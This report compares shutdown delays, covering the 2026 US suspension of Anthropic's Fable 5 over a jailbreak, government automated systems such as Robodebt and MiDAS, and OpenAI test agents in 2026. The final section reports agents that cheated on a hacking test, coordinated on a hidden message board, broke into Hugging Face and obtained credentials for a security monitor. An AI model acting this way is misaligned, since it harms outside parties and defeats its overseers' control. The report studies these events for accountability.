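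But Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that people don't state their nationality when they register for such services and can easily disguise their location with a VPN. Even a reliable location check would not have been enough, because under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving access to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco would therefore have counted as an export to Canada. Lutnick had also threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the safest way to comply was to cut off everyone.

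The rule also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed online under the order, and Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights. According to R Street Institute, nothing in the order stopped an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

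### Export law and remote access

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials can send these letters without first consulting the public, and had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a power to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

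Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why Fable 5 posed this risk, and his licence requirement covered every country, including US allies.

The main legal doubt is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and the user gets only text. Mayer Brown cites three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department treated remote access to software as outside the export rules. A bill to bring remote access under those rules was still before Congress, which suggests that its supporters did not think existing law covered it.

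Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply: access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign company can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed export rule does not cover giving a foreigner that version. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and thought some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

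Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Doubts about the directive's legality made little difference on 12 June, because Anthropic obeyed it that night while publicly objecting. A developer willing to risk prosecution could have kept the model running while the courts considered the directive.

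### The dispute over the jailbreak

Both sides broadly agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. They disagree about how dangerous this was and about who refused to cooperate.

In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials said they had taken Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". They said they urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily, and that he asked for more time and information but promised nothing. A senior White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours". Someone close to Anthropic told Politico that there had been no such request, only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

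Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon had called senior officials. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic mainly argues that the jailbreak gave people nothing new. It reports that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which was far less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, when it had filed to sell shares to the public and investors valued it at $965 billion. The tests also support a narrower conclusion than the company suggests, because they show that the results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but not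 that the same method could never have unlocked anything worse.

Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending their systems normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not wholly independent. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved and thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. He organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Many people in this field want such models for their own work, so they have a stake too, but they also know what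 the models can do.

The best argument for the order is that waiting was too dangerous. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the order as a conservative move to stop the export first and settle the technical merits afterwards. That is a reasonable response to a danger that could do irreversible damage in a day, but it does not by itself explain why officials left other models alone if those models could produce the same results. An administration official told Axios that they did not see the other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

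Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, which was fairly ordinary. Officials seem to have worried more about the Mythos-level abilities behind the safeguards, so any failure of those safeguards would have alarmed them. But a narrow jailbreak is weak evidence that someone could reach those abilities, and the government has not published stronger evidence.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. In March, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According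 to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have given officials a reason to issue an order that some of them already wanted, although David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the earlier feuds had nothing to do with it.

### The return in stages

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The US official who spoke to Axios said that the company tried to prove it had already solved the problem, but that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found its changes inadequate and prompted more. Access then returned in stages:

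| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | Still offline | Approved for selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Still limited to selected partners |
| After 1 July | To follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, with no date given | Talks continue on access for other Glasswing partners |

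Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could specify who would use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick attached a list of approved organisations and exempted their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account, so its return depended on better safeguards.

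Anthropic's main fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 users get a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment fits poorly with the official's account, though safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap that needs closing.

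The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but doesn't say how often it happens, so outsiders can't tell whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Fable 5 was already the company's most cautious release, with classifiers deliberately set to block many requests that were probably innocent, and users had complained. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, since a programmer repairing a flaw and an attacker looking for one can ask much the same question.

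The 99% figure also applies only to the technique Amazon reported. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that Anthropic had warned someone might still develop a universal jailbreak. The suspension closed one known gap in the safeguards but did not reduce the underlying model's hacking ability.

### What customers did for 18 days

Most customers could switch to another model, and the error message in Willison's log named one. Companies had more to do: Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find every internal tool that sent requests to the suspended models, including software that automatically adopted the newest version, and to turn it off or redirect it. The law firm also advised them to check which foreign employees had access. A replacement model might need new approval under a company's own rules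 or its promises to clients.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes a gap in service contracts, which often compensate customers for short outages and let them leave after very long ones. The 18-day outage fell between the two. Customers had no warning of the order and no part in the talks that ended it. The firm suggests that future contracts should explicitly cover government suspensions and require suppliers to have a substitute ready.

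Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it. The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more because its users were protecting important systems. Axios reported that the suspension had weakened the cyber defences of US allies. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5, but only for selected organisations in the United States.

### The missing standard for future orders

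On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had used, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick did not answer these questions for other developers. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick withdrew the controls in return for Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

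Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work someone needs to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

A shared scale would be better than arguing over whether one finding is serious. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two points, which is a reason for someone other than the developers to do the scoring. The draft also sets no score that would justify taking a model offline, and it would not bind the government.

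In July the official framework was still an executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. OpenAI had already delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and given the model to a small group of vetted partners. Checking a model before launch spares customers a sudden withdrawal. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to. He expected more rules, but in mid-July developers still had no published test for whether releasing a model would lead to the same order.

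## Automated decision systems stopped after years of harm

The US government stopped Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, but governments have been much slower to stop their own automated systems. Australia spent more than four years billing people on benefits for debts that many did not owe. Dutch officials wrongly accused parents of fraud from 2005 to 2019, and Michigan's unemployment agency let software issue fraud findings on its own for 22 months.

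Several of these systems were simple rules or statistical scores that few people would now call AI. This report includes them because they were easy to turn off. They could not resist a shutdown, no outsider had a copy, and the authorities that ran them could have stopped them on any working day. Almost all of the delay was therefore time spent detecting the harm or deciding whether to stop the system.

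### How income averaging creates a false debt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy behind the payments.

Under that law, the amount a person receives depends on what they earn in each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme explains in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), how Human Services derived fortnightly earnings from these totals. Software compared the employer's total with the earnings the person had declared. If the two differed, the person had to explain why online. If they did not respond, could not explain the difference or agreed with the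 employer's total, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as their actual pay.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and is unemployed for the other half. She declares everything correctly. Under a simplified benefit rule, she can receive up to $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

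| Amount per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she correctly received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due according to the averaged pay | Not considered | $75 |
| False debt | $0 | $425 |

The software calculates that she was overpaid by $425 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in total. Robodebt also added a 10% penalty to many debts, which would bring her bill to $6,077.50, even though she owes nothing.

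Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote a report for the commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that it fails for casual workers and for most students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Human Services had used averaging before Robodebt, but rarely, and usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that their pay had been regular. Its staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, asking employers for details if the person could not resolve the difference. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

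People who received a letter had to reconstruct earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had closed. The department had deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some people logged in, saw that the annual total was correct and confirmed it, without any warning that the software would use it to calculate a debt.

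### What officials knew about Robodebt

Officials had good evidence against averaging before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) makes it possible to follow the warnings from one office to the next:

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services finds that just over 95% of averaged debts differ from those its staff calculate by hand | It continues to develop the scheme |
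| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | Social Services objects in January 2015 |
| February 2015 | A briefing informs the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the law would have to change | The proposal to Cabinet says nothing about averaging |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | Human Services neither appeals nor stops averaging |
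| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz sends draft advice that averaging is not permissible | Social Services pays the bill but never has the advice completed |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors say there is no legal basis for averaging | Human Services takes five months to ask the Solicitor-General |
| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General agrees with the solicitors | The minister responsible hears of it on 29 October |

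The 2014 test should have ended any plan to use averaging without further checks. It does not prove that 95% of the debts were wholly false, since some may have differed by only a few dollars.

According to LSJ, there is no evidence that Human Services received the 2014 legal advice at the time. But about two months later, in January 2015, Social Services sent Human Services its objections, and Human Services responded by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from the briefing. The proposal that reached Cabinet's budget committee in March went further and promised no change to how officials assessed income.

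The commission concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal problem had disappeared from the proposal. Morrison rejected the findings against him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared him and three senior officials of corrupt conduct. It found that two other officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One was Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, who had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the proposal.

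Frontline staff noticed the fault too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisors in early 2016 that the new process could not establish whether a debt was real. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. By then, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had explained the problem with averaging to the minister. The department's figures showed that averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

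This led to a partial withdrawal. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017, and from February to August it suspended averaging for people who had received a letter but not finished their review. It also improved the website and required staff to take a manual step before the software averaged anyone's income. These changes did not fix the basic fault, and averaging resumed.

An investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, helped to keep the scheme going. In early 2017 the Ombudsman asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department at first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed the scheme. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, was the other official the National Anti-Corruption Commission found corrupt. It found that she had intentionally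 misled the Ombudsman.

The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the debts raised by the system were accurate given the information available. Ministers cited the report against their critics for the next two years. An independent review can delay a system's withdrawal if the reviewer has to depend on the system's operators for evidence.

### The end of Robodebt

Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato went to court separately in 2019. Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. But to prepare a defence, the department had to ask government lawyers whether averaging was legal, and their answers eventually forced it to give way. On 19 November 2019, eight weeks after the Solicitor-General's opinion, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. It settled Amato's case that month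 and closed the whole scheme on 30 June 2020.

The government promised refunds in May 2020. According to the commission, it repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, puts the total illegitimate debt at A$1.73 billion, charged to about 433,000 people. The refunds therefore seem to be included in the A$1.751 billion, and adding the two would count the same money twice. The government had expected the wider package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

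The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after becoming caught up in the scheme, and was confident that there were other such deaths.

Robodebt's detection time depends on who counts as able to act. Social Services' lawyers and senior officials had identified the legal problem before anyone received a debt. If they count, detection time was zero and the decision took more than four years. Even if detection is dated to the newspaper stories of January 2017, the government took almost three more years to decide. The department announced the end of averaging within days of the minister's order.

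### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. Between 2005 and 2019, it wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and ordered them to repay the whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, it also used a statistical model to decide which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. Those with the highest scores went to an official, who could not see why the score was high.

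One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it tended to get higher scores. Foreign parents living legally in the country could receive the allowance, so nationality did not determine whether a claim was valid. Using nationality sent more of these families to the fraud investigators. The model could then learn from every mistake the investigators found, even if unchecked Dutch parents were making the same mistakes.

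The score did not set the amount a family had to repay. Officials applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid childcare bill could cost parents the full year's allowance. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. Many of the accusations came from investigations of whole childminding agencies, and some predated the model. Nobody knows how many families would have avoided harm if the tax authority had never used a score.

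The authority stopped payments to the parents it did accuse, seized part of their income and often refused to let them repay their debts in instalments. Parents lost homes and jobs, and some marriages ended. Dutch statisticians later found that youth services had taken more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, although the figures can't show how often the debts were the cause.

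Parents had complained for years before anyone with influence inside the tax authority took their side. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, concluded in a memo that the authority had acted unlawfully towards some 300 families connected to a single childminding agency and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman recommended compensation for the same families that August, but most of the public learned of the scandal only in September 2018, when journalists reported on it.

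The tax authority removed nationality from the model in October 2018. A parliamentary committee described the affair as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. It had promised each affected parent at least €30,000, and officials were still processing claims years later.

The longest delay here was in detection, with about 12 years between the first wrongful accusations and Palmen's memo. Counting all of that time as a delay in detection is generous to the state, because judges heard parents' appeals throughout, had the facts of individual cases and still upheld the repayments. Officials could therefore tell themselves that the courts had approved their actions, much as Australian ministers relied on the Ombudsman.

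### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software that searched benefit claims for inconsistencies and could decide without human help that someone had committed fraud. It made such decisions from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, including on claims dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases.

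State law set the fraud penalty at 400%, the Associated Press (2017) reported, so a person accused of fraudulently obtaining $1,000 could owe $5,000 in repayment and penalties. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

MiDAS made much the same mistake as Robodebt, but with a shorter averaging period. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had spread people's wages evenly across each 13-week quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 every week and hidden a job while claiming. This practice led to 72% of the fraud findings that the agency had overturned by May 2017 in a review of cases with some human involvement. The US Department of Labor has since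 forbidden it.

Michigan published several error rates, which describe different groups of cases:

| Group of cases | Share the agency overturned |
|---|---|
| 22,427 decided by the software alone, in the first review | 93% |
| All those decided by the software alone, in the full review | 85% |
| 22,589 flagged by the software, then referred to an investigator | 44% |

The first figure comes from the Associated Press (2017) and the other two from MIRS News Service. None of them exactly measures how many of the accused were innocent. When the only evidence was a quarterly average, the agency overturned the finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers did not. Some people whose findings were overturned this way may have been overpaid, but the agency had accused them of deliberate fraud on evidence that could not show they had worked in the weeks in question.

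The third row shows that adding a person is not enough to make an automated decision safe. The investigators got far fewer cases wrong, although they may have received a different mix of cases. They still accused thousands of people on grounds the agency later abandoned.

It is unclear when the agency's leaders first understood the problem. Several claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making automatic findings in August. The people who decided appeals must have seen the problem earlier, since the state auditor reported in February 2016 that they had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). The public learned the 93% figure in December 2016, and the state moved the agency's director to another job in January 2017.

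Ending automatic decisions did not help people who had already been found to have committed fraud. In August 2017, the agency finished reviewing more than 62,000 cases in which the accused had not appealed. It overturned about 44,000 and began refunding $20.8 million, as WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports. In 2022, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

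MiDAS accused people of fraud on its own for 22 months, and the agency then took two years to review the results. Turning off the software prevented new false accusations, but the agency had to go back through the files to undo the existing ones. The same would be true of any AI system whose decisions other computers and officials had already acted on.

### Why officials took years to respond

The victims were scattered, and each saw only their own case. Someone who received a Robodebt letter and knew the debt was wrong couldn't tell whether the cause was a typing error or a fault affecting 400,000 people. Customers misidentified by Rite Aid's facial recognition also couldn't tell whether the same thing was happening to others. The tribunal decisions that set aside Robodebt debts might have shown the pattern, but the tribunal did not publish them.

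Officials also tended not to believe the victims, because people who have committed fraud deny it too. Australian ministers talked repeatedly about welfare cheats, although the commission found very little fraud. The commission also found that the human services minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the press to discourage criticism. Anyone thinking of going to a journalist in early 2017 could see that their own information might be used in the same way.

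All three authorities made people prove that they had done nothing wrong, and treated a failure to respond much like an admission. In Robodebt's 2015 trial, about 60% of people did not respond to attempts to contact them. Many letters in the later scheme went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer used. Michigan's auditor found that the unemployment agency had not given people adequate notice of accusations in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. When people did not contest a debt because they had never learned of the accusation, the authority could still count the debt as a success.

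This made errors look like good results. If the government wrongly demanded $5,000 from someone, it recorded $5,000 of recovered money, so the more the software overcharged people, the more it seemed to save. Most of the other systems described here embarrassed their owners as soon as they failed, while Robodebt appeared to be helping to balance the budget.

Officials therefore had strong reasons not to look too closely. In 2015, stopping Robodebt would have meant giving up a promised saving. By 2018, it would also have meant repaying hundreds of millions of dollars and explaining why earlier warnings had not been acted on. The Attorney-General's Department describes several moments when people seem to have avoided learning more. A briefing on the disappointing trial never went to Campbell. The commission found that in January 2017 she stopped her staff from responding to a request for legal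 advice on averaging because she feared that the Ombudsman would learn the scheme was unlawful. Later that year, she decided that the consultancy PwC should not deliver a critical report it had almost finished. A department can behave this way without being corrupt, and Campbell was one of the three officials cleared of corrupt conduct in 2026.

The harm formula multiplies the rate of harm by the length of the delay, and none of these authorities tracked the rate. They could have measured it cheaply by properly investigating a few random cases before sending a demand. If 93% of a system's findings are wrong, an official who checks ten of them at random will almost certainly find at least seven errors. Human Services made such a comparison in 2014 and went ahead anyway, so measurement also needs an agreed error rate at which the system stops. Someone outside the department should probably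 do the measuring. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In different circumstances, England withdrew an unfair grading algorithm within days. After the COVID-19 pandemic forced schools to cancel the summer 2020 exams, teachers submitted a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, worried that teachers would be too generous, so it used an algorithm to decide how many of each grade a school should receive, based on the school's earlier results and adjusted for the past attainment of its current students. The algorithm then assigned the grades in the order teachers had ranked the students.

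The algorithm could deny a top grade to an excellent student at a school with poor past results because few students there had ever earned one. It gave more weight to teachers' predictions in small classes, which are more common at private schools. About 39% of the A-level grades students received on 13 August were lower than their teachers had predicted.

Students protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government gave in and replaced each student's grade with the teacher's grade if that was higher. The problem was detected within hours, but the government took four days to decide, even though ministers had been clearly warned before results day. Scotland had published grades from a similar process on 4 August and abandoned them a week later.

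Hundreds of thousands of students got their grades on the same morning, and many could compare them with what their teachers had expected. They quickly learned that others had the same complaint. Nobody suspected them of cheating, and their parents, teachers and members of Parliament took up their cause. University places depended on the grades, so the government could not spend months on a review. Keeping the algorithm also saved the government no money.

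Ministers also had an alternative ready, since schools had already submitted the teachers' grades. Teachers had been generous, and some students got their higher grades only after their chosen university course had filled up. But the government could accept these problems at once, whereas Australia had no other way to get the savings it had promised.

### A Dutch student grant score, 2012 to 2023

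DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, kept using dubious risk scores after the Dutch government fell in 2021. It had been scoring students since 2012 to find those who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while living with their parents. Inspectors were more likely to visit students with high scores. If the inspectors decided that a student had lied, DUO demanded the money back and added a fine.

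Unlike the childcare model, DUO's score did not use nationality. It depended on the type of education, the student's age and the distance between the student's address and the parents' home. Vocational students and those who lived close to their parents received higher scores. These traits were more common among students with a migration background, so inspectors visited those students more often. Deleting a sensitive input, as the tax authority had done in 2018, would not have fixed the score because it used none.

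Journalists found the pattern by asking lawyers about the students they had defended, nearly all of whom had a migration background. The education minister suspended the score in June 2023, soon after they published their findings. PwC then examined the system for the government and reported in March 2024 that it had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. The minister apologised. In November 2024, his successor set aside €61 million to return grants and fines to more than 10,000 current and former students. The repayments covered even those who may have been living with their parents, because DUO had selected them unlawfully.

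Detection took about 11 years, but the minister suspended the score within days or weeks of journalists exposing it. The childcare scandal had probably made politicians quicker to believe the accusation, but it had not led DUO to check the score. Journalists had to find the pattern through defence lawyers, although DUO could have looked for it in its own records for more than two years after the government resigned.

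## Stopping AI agents in testing and internal use in 2026

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out a long task without a person approving each step. Unlike Robodebt and the other government systems, which produced scores, debts and grades, an agent can act on other people's computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own.

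Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents ran on models that no customer could use, unlike Claude Fable 5, which was on public sale when the US government ordered it offline. These agents should have been even easier to stop than a new chatbot such as Tay, because OpenAI would lose no sales. But unreleased models also have no public users to complain, and testers turn off some safeguards to measure everything a model can do.

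### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public with stronger safeguards. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

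The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found they could leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), said the agents were looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They attacked another company to get around this check, but OpenAI was not running one.

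The two reports together give this sequence:

| Date and time (2026, UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some forbidden access at about this time |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the ExploitGym agents, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the shared service and takes it offline |
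| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face's computers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
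| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

### The warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The clearest sign was an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using a shared service as a message board and a route to other computers. The employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

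That advice is easier to understand because this was a hacking test, where behaviour that would alarm a security team elsewhere can look like normal progress. OpenAI also says its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board or grasp its importance in early July. But the people on call knew enough to consider stopping the test, so the 22 days from that alert to the stop on 19 July count as decision time.

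The shutdown of 5 July was a partial fix. OpenAI took the shared service offline, replaced it with a clean copy, which erased the agents' messages, and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the replacement came online, and they set up a new message board later that day. OpenAI notes that these agents ran on a model trained while the earlier board existed. Some of that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, so the tendency to do so was probably in the model's weights, which replacing the service did not change.

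### How OpenAI traced the agents

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and shut the agents out within three days of its start. The company reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

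The alert on 19 July was instead about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The company began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the security monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. The technical report does not describe agents using these to stop the tool's alerts, but they came close to being able to interfere with it.

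The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and called the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had found the address of OpenAI's shared service in its own investigation. The companies needed to compare their evidence to see that they were investigating the same attack.

OpenAI stopped the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, about eight and a half days after the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than seven weeks after the forbidden internet access in May. The shortest figure is the least relevant to Hugging Face, because the attack had already been over for six days.

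Hugging Face's own lock-out and the sudden end of many agents' runs on 12 July had already stopped the attack. Those runs included all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as its main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs but could not identify it. The remaining agents continued without their coordinators and downloaded some of Hugging Face's private code early on 13 July.

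### Finding every copy of the model

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, but turning off the research model took longer. By 23 July, staff had locked the weights and reported that all work using that family of models was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all remaining training and use of the model and models derived from it. Four days later, it found and shut down one more saved version that had been running with little traffic.

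These dates do not really conflict, since each step covered something the previous one had missed or left out. The shutdown therefore took about ten days, starting with the first stops on 19 July. OpenAI had trouble finding everything it wanted to turn off, even though no customers needed a replacement and nobody outside the company had the weights. A large AI company runs many experiments at once on slightly different versions of a model, and an experiment with little activity is easy to overlook.

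OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. It told Wijk and colleagues that it had also encrypted the model and cut off its own researchers' access.

### What the agents left behind

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. The agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production computers, downloaded four private code repositories and gathered passwords for several internal systems. Hugging Face could replace the passwords, but it could not recall the copied data. The agents had also moved some private data, partly encrypted, through public pages where outsiders might have found it.

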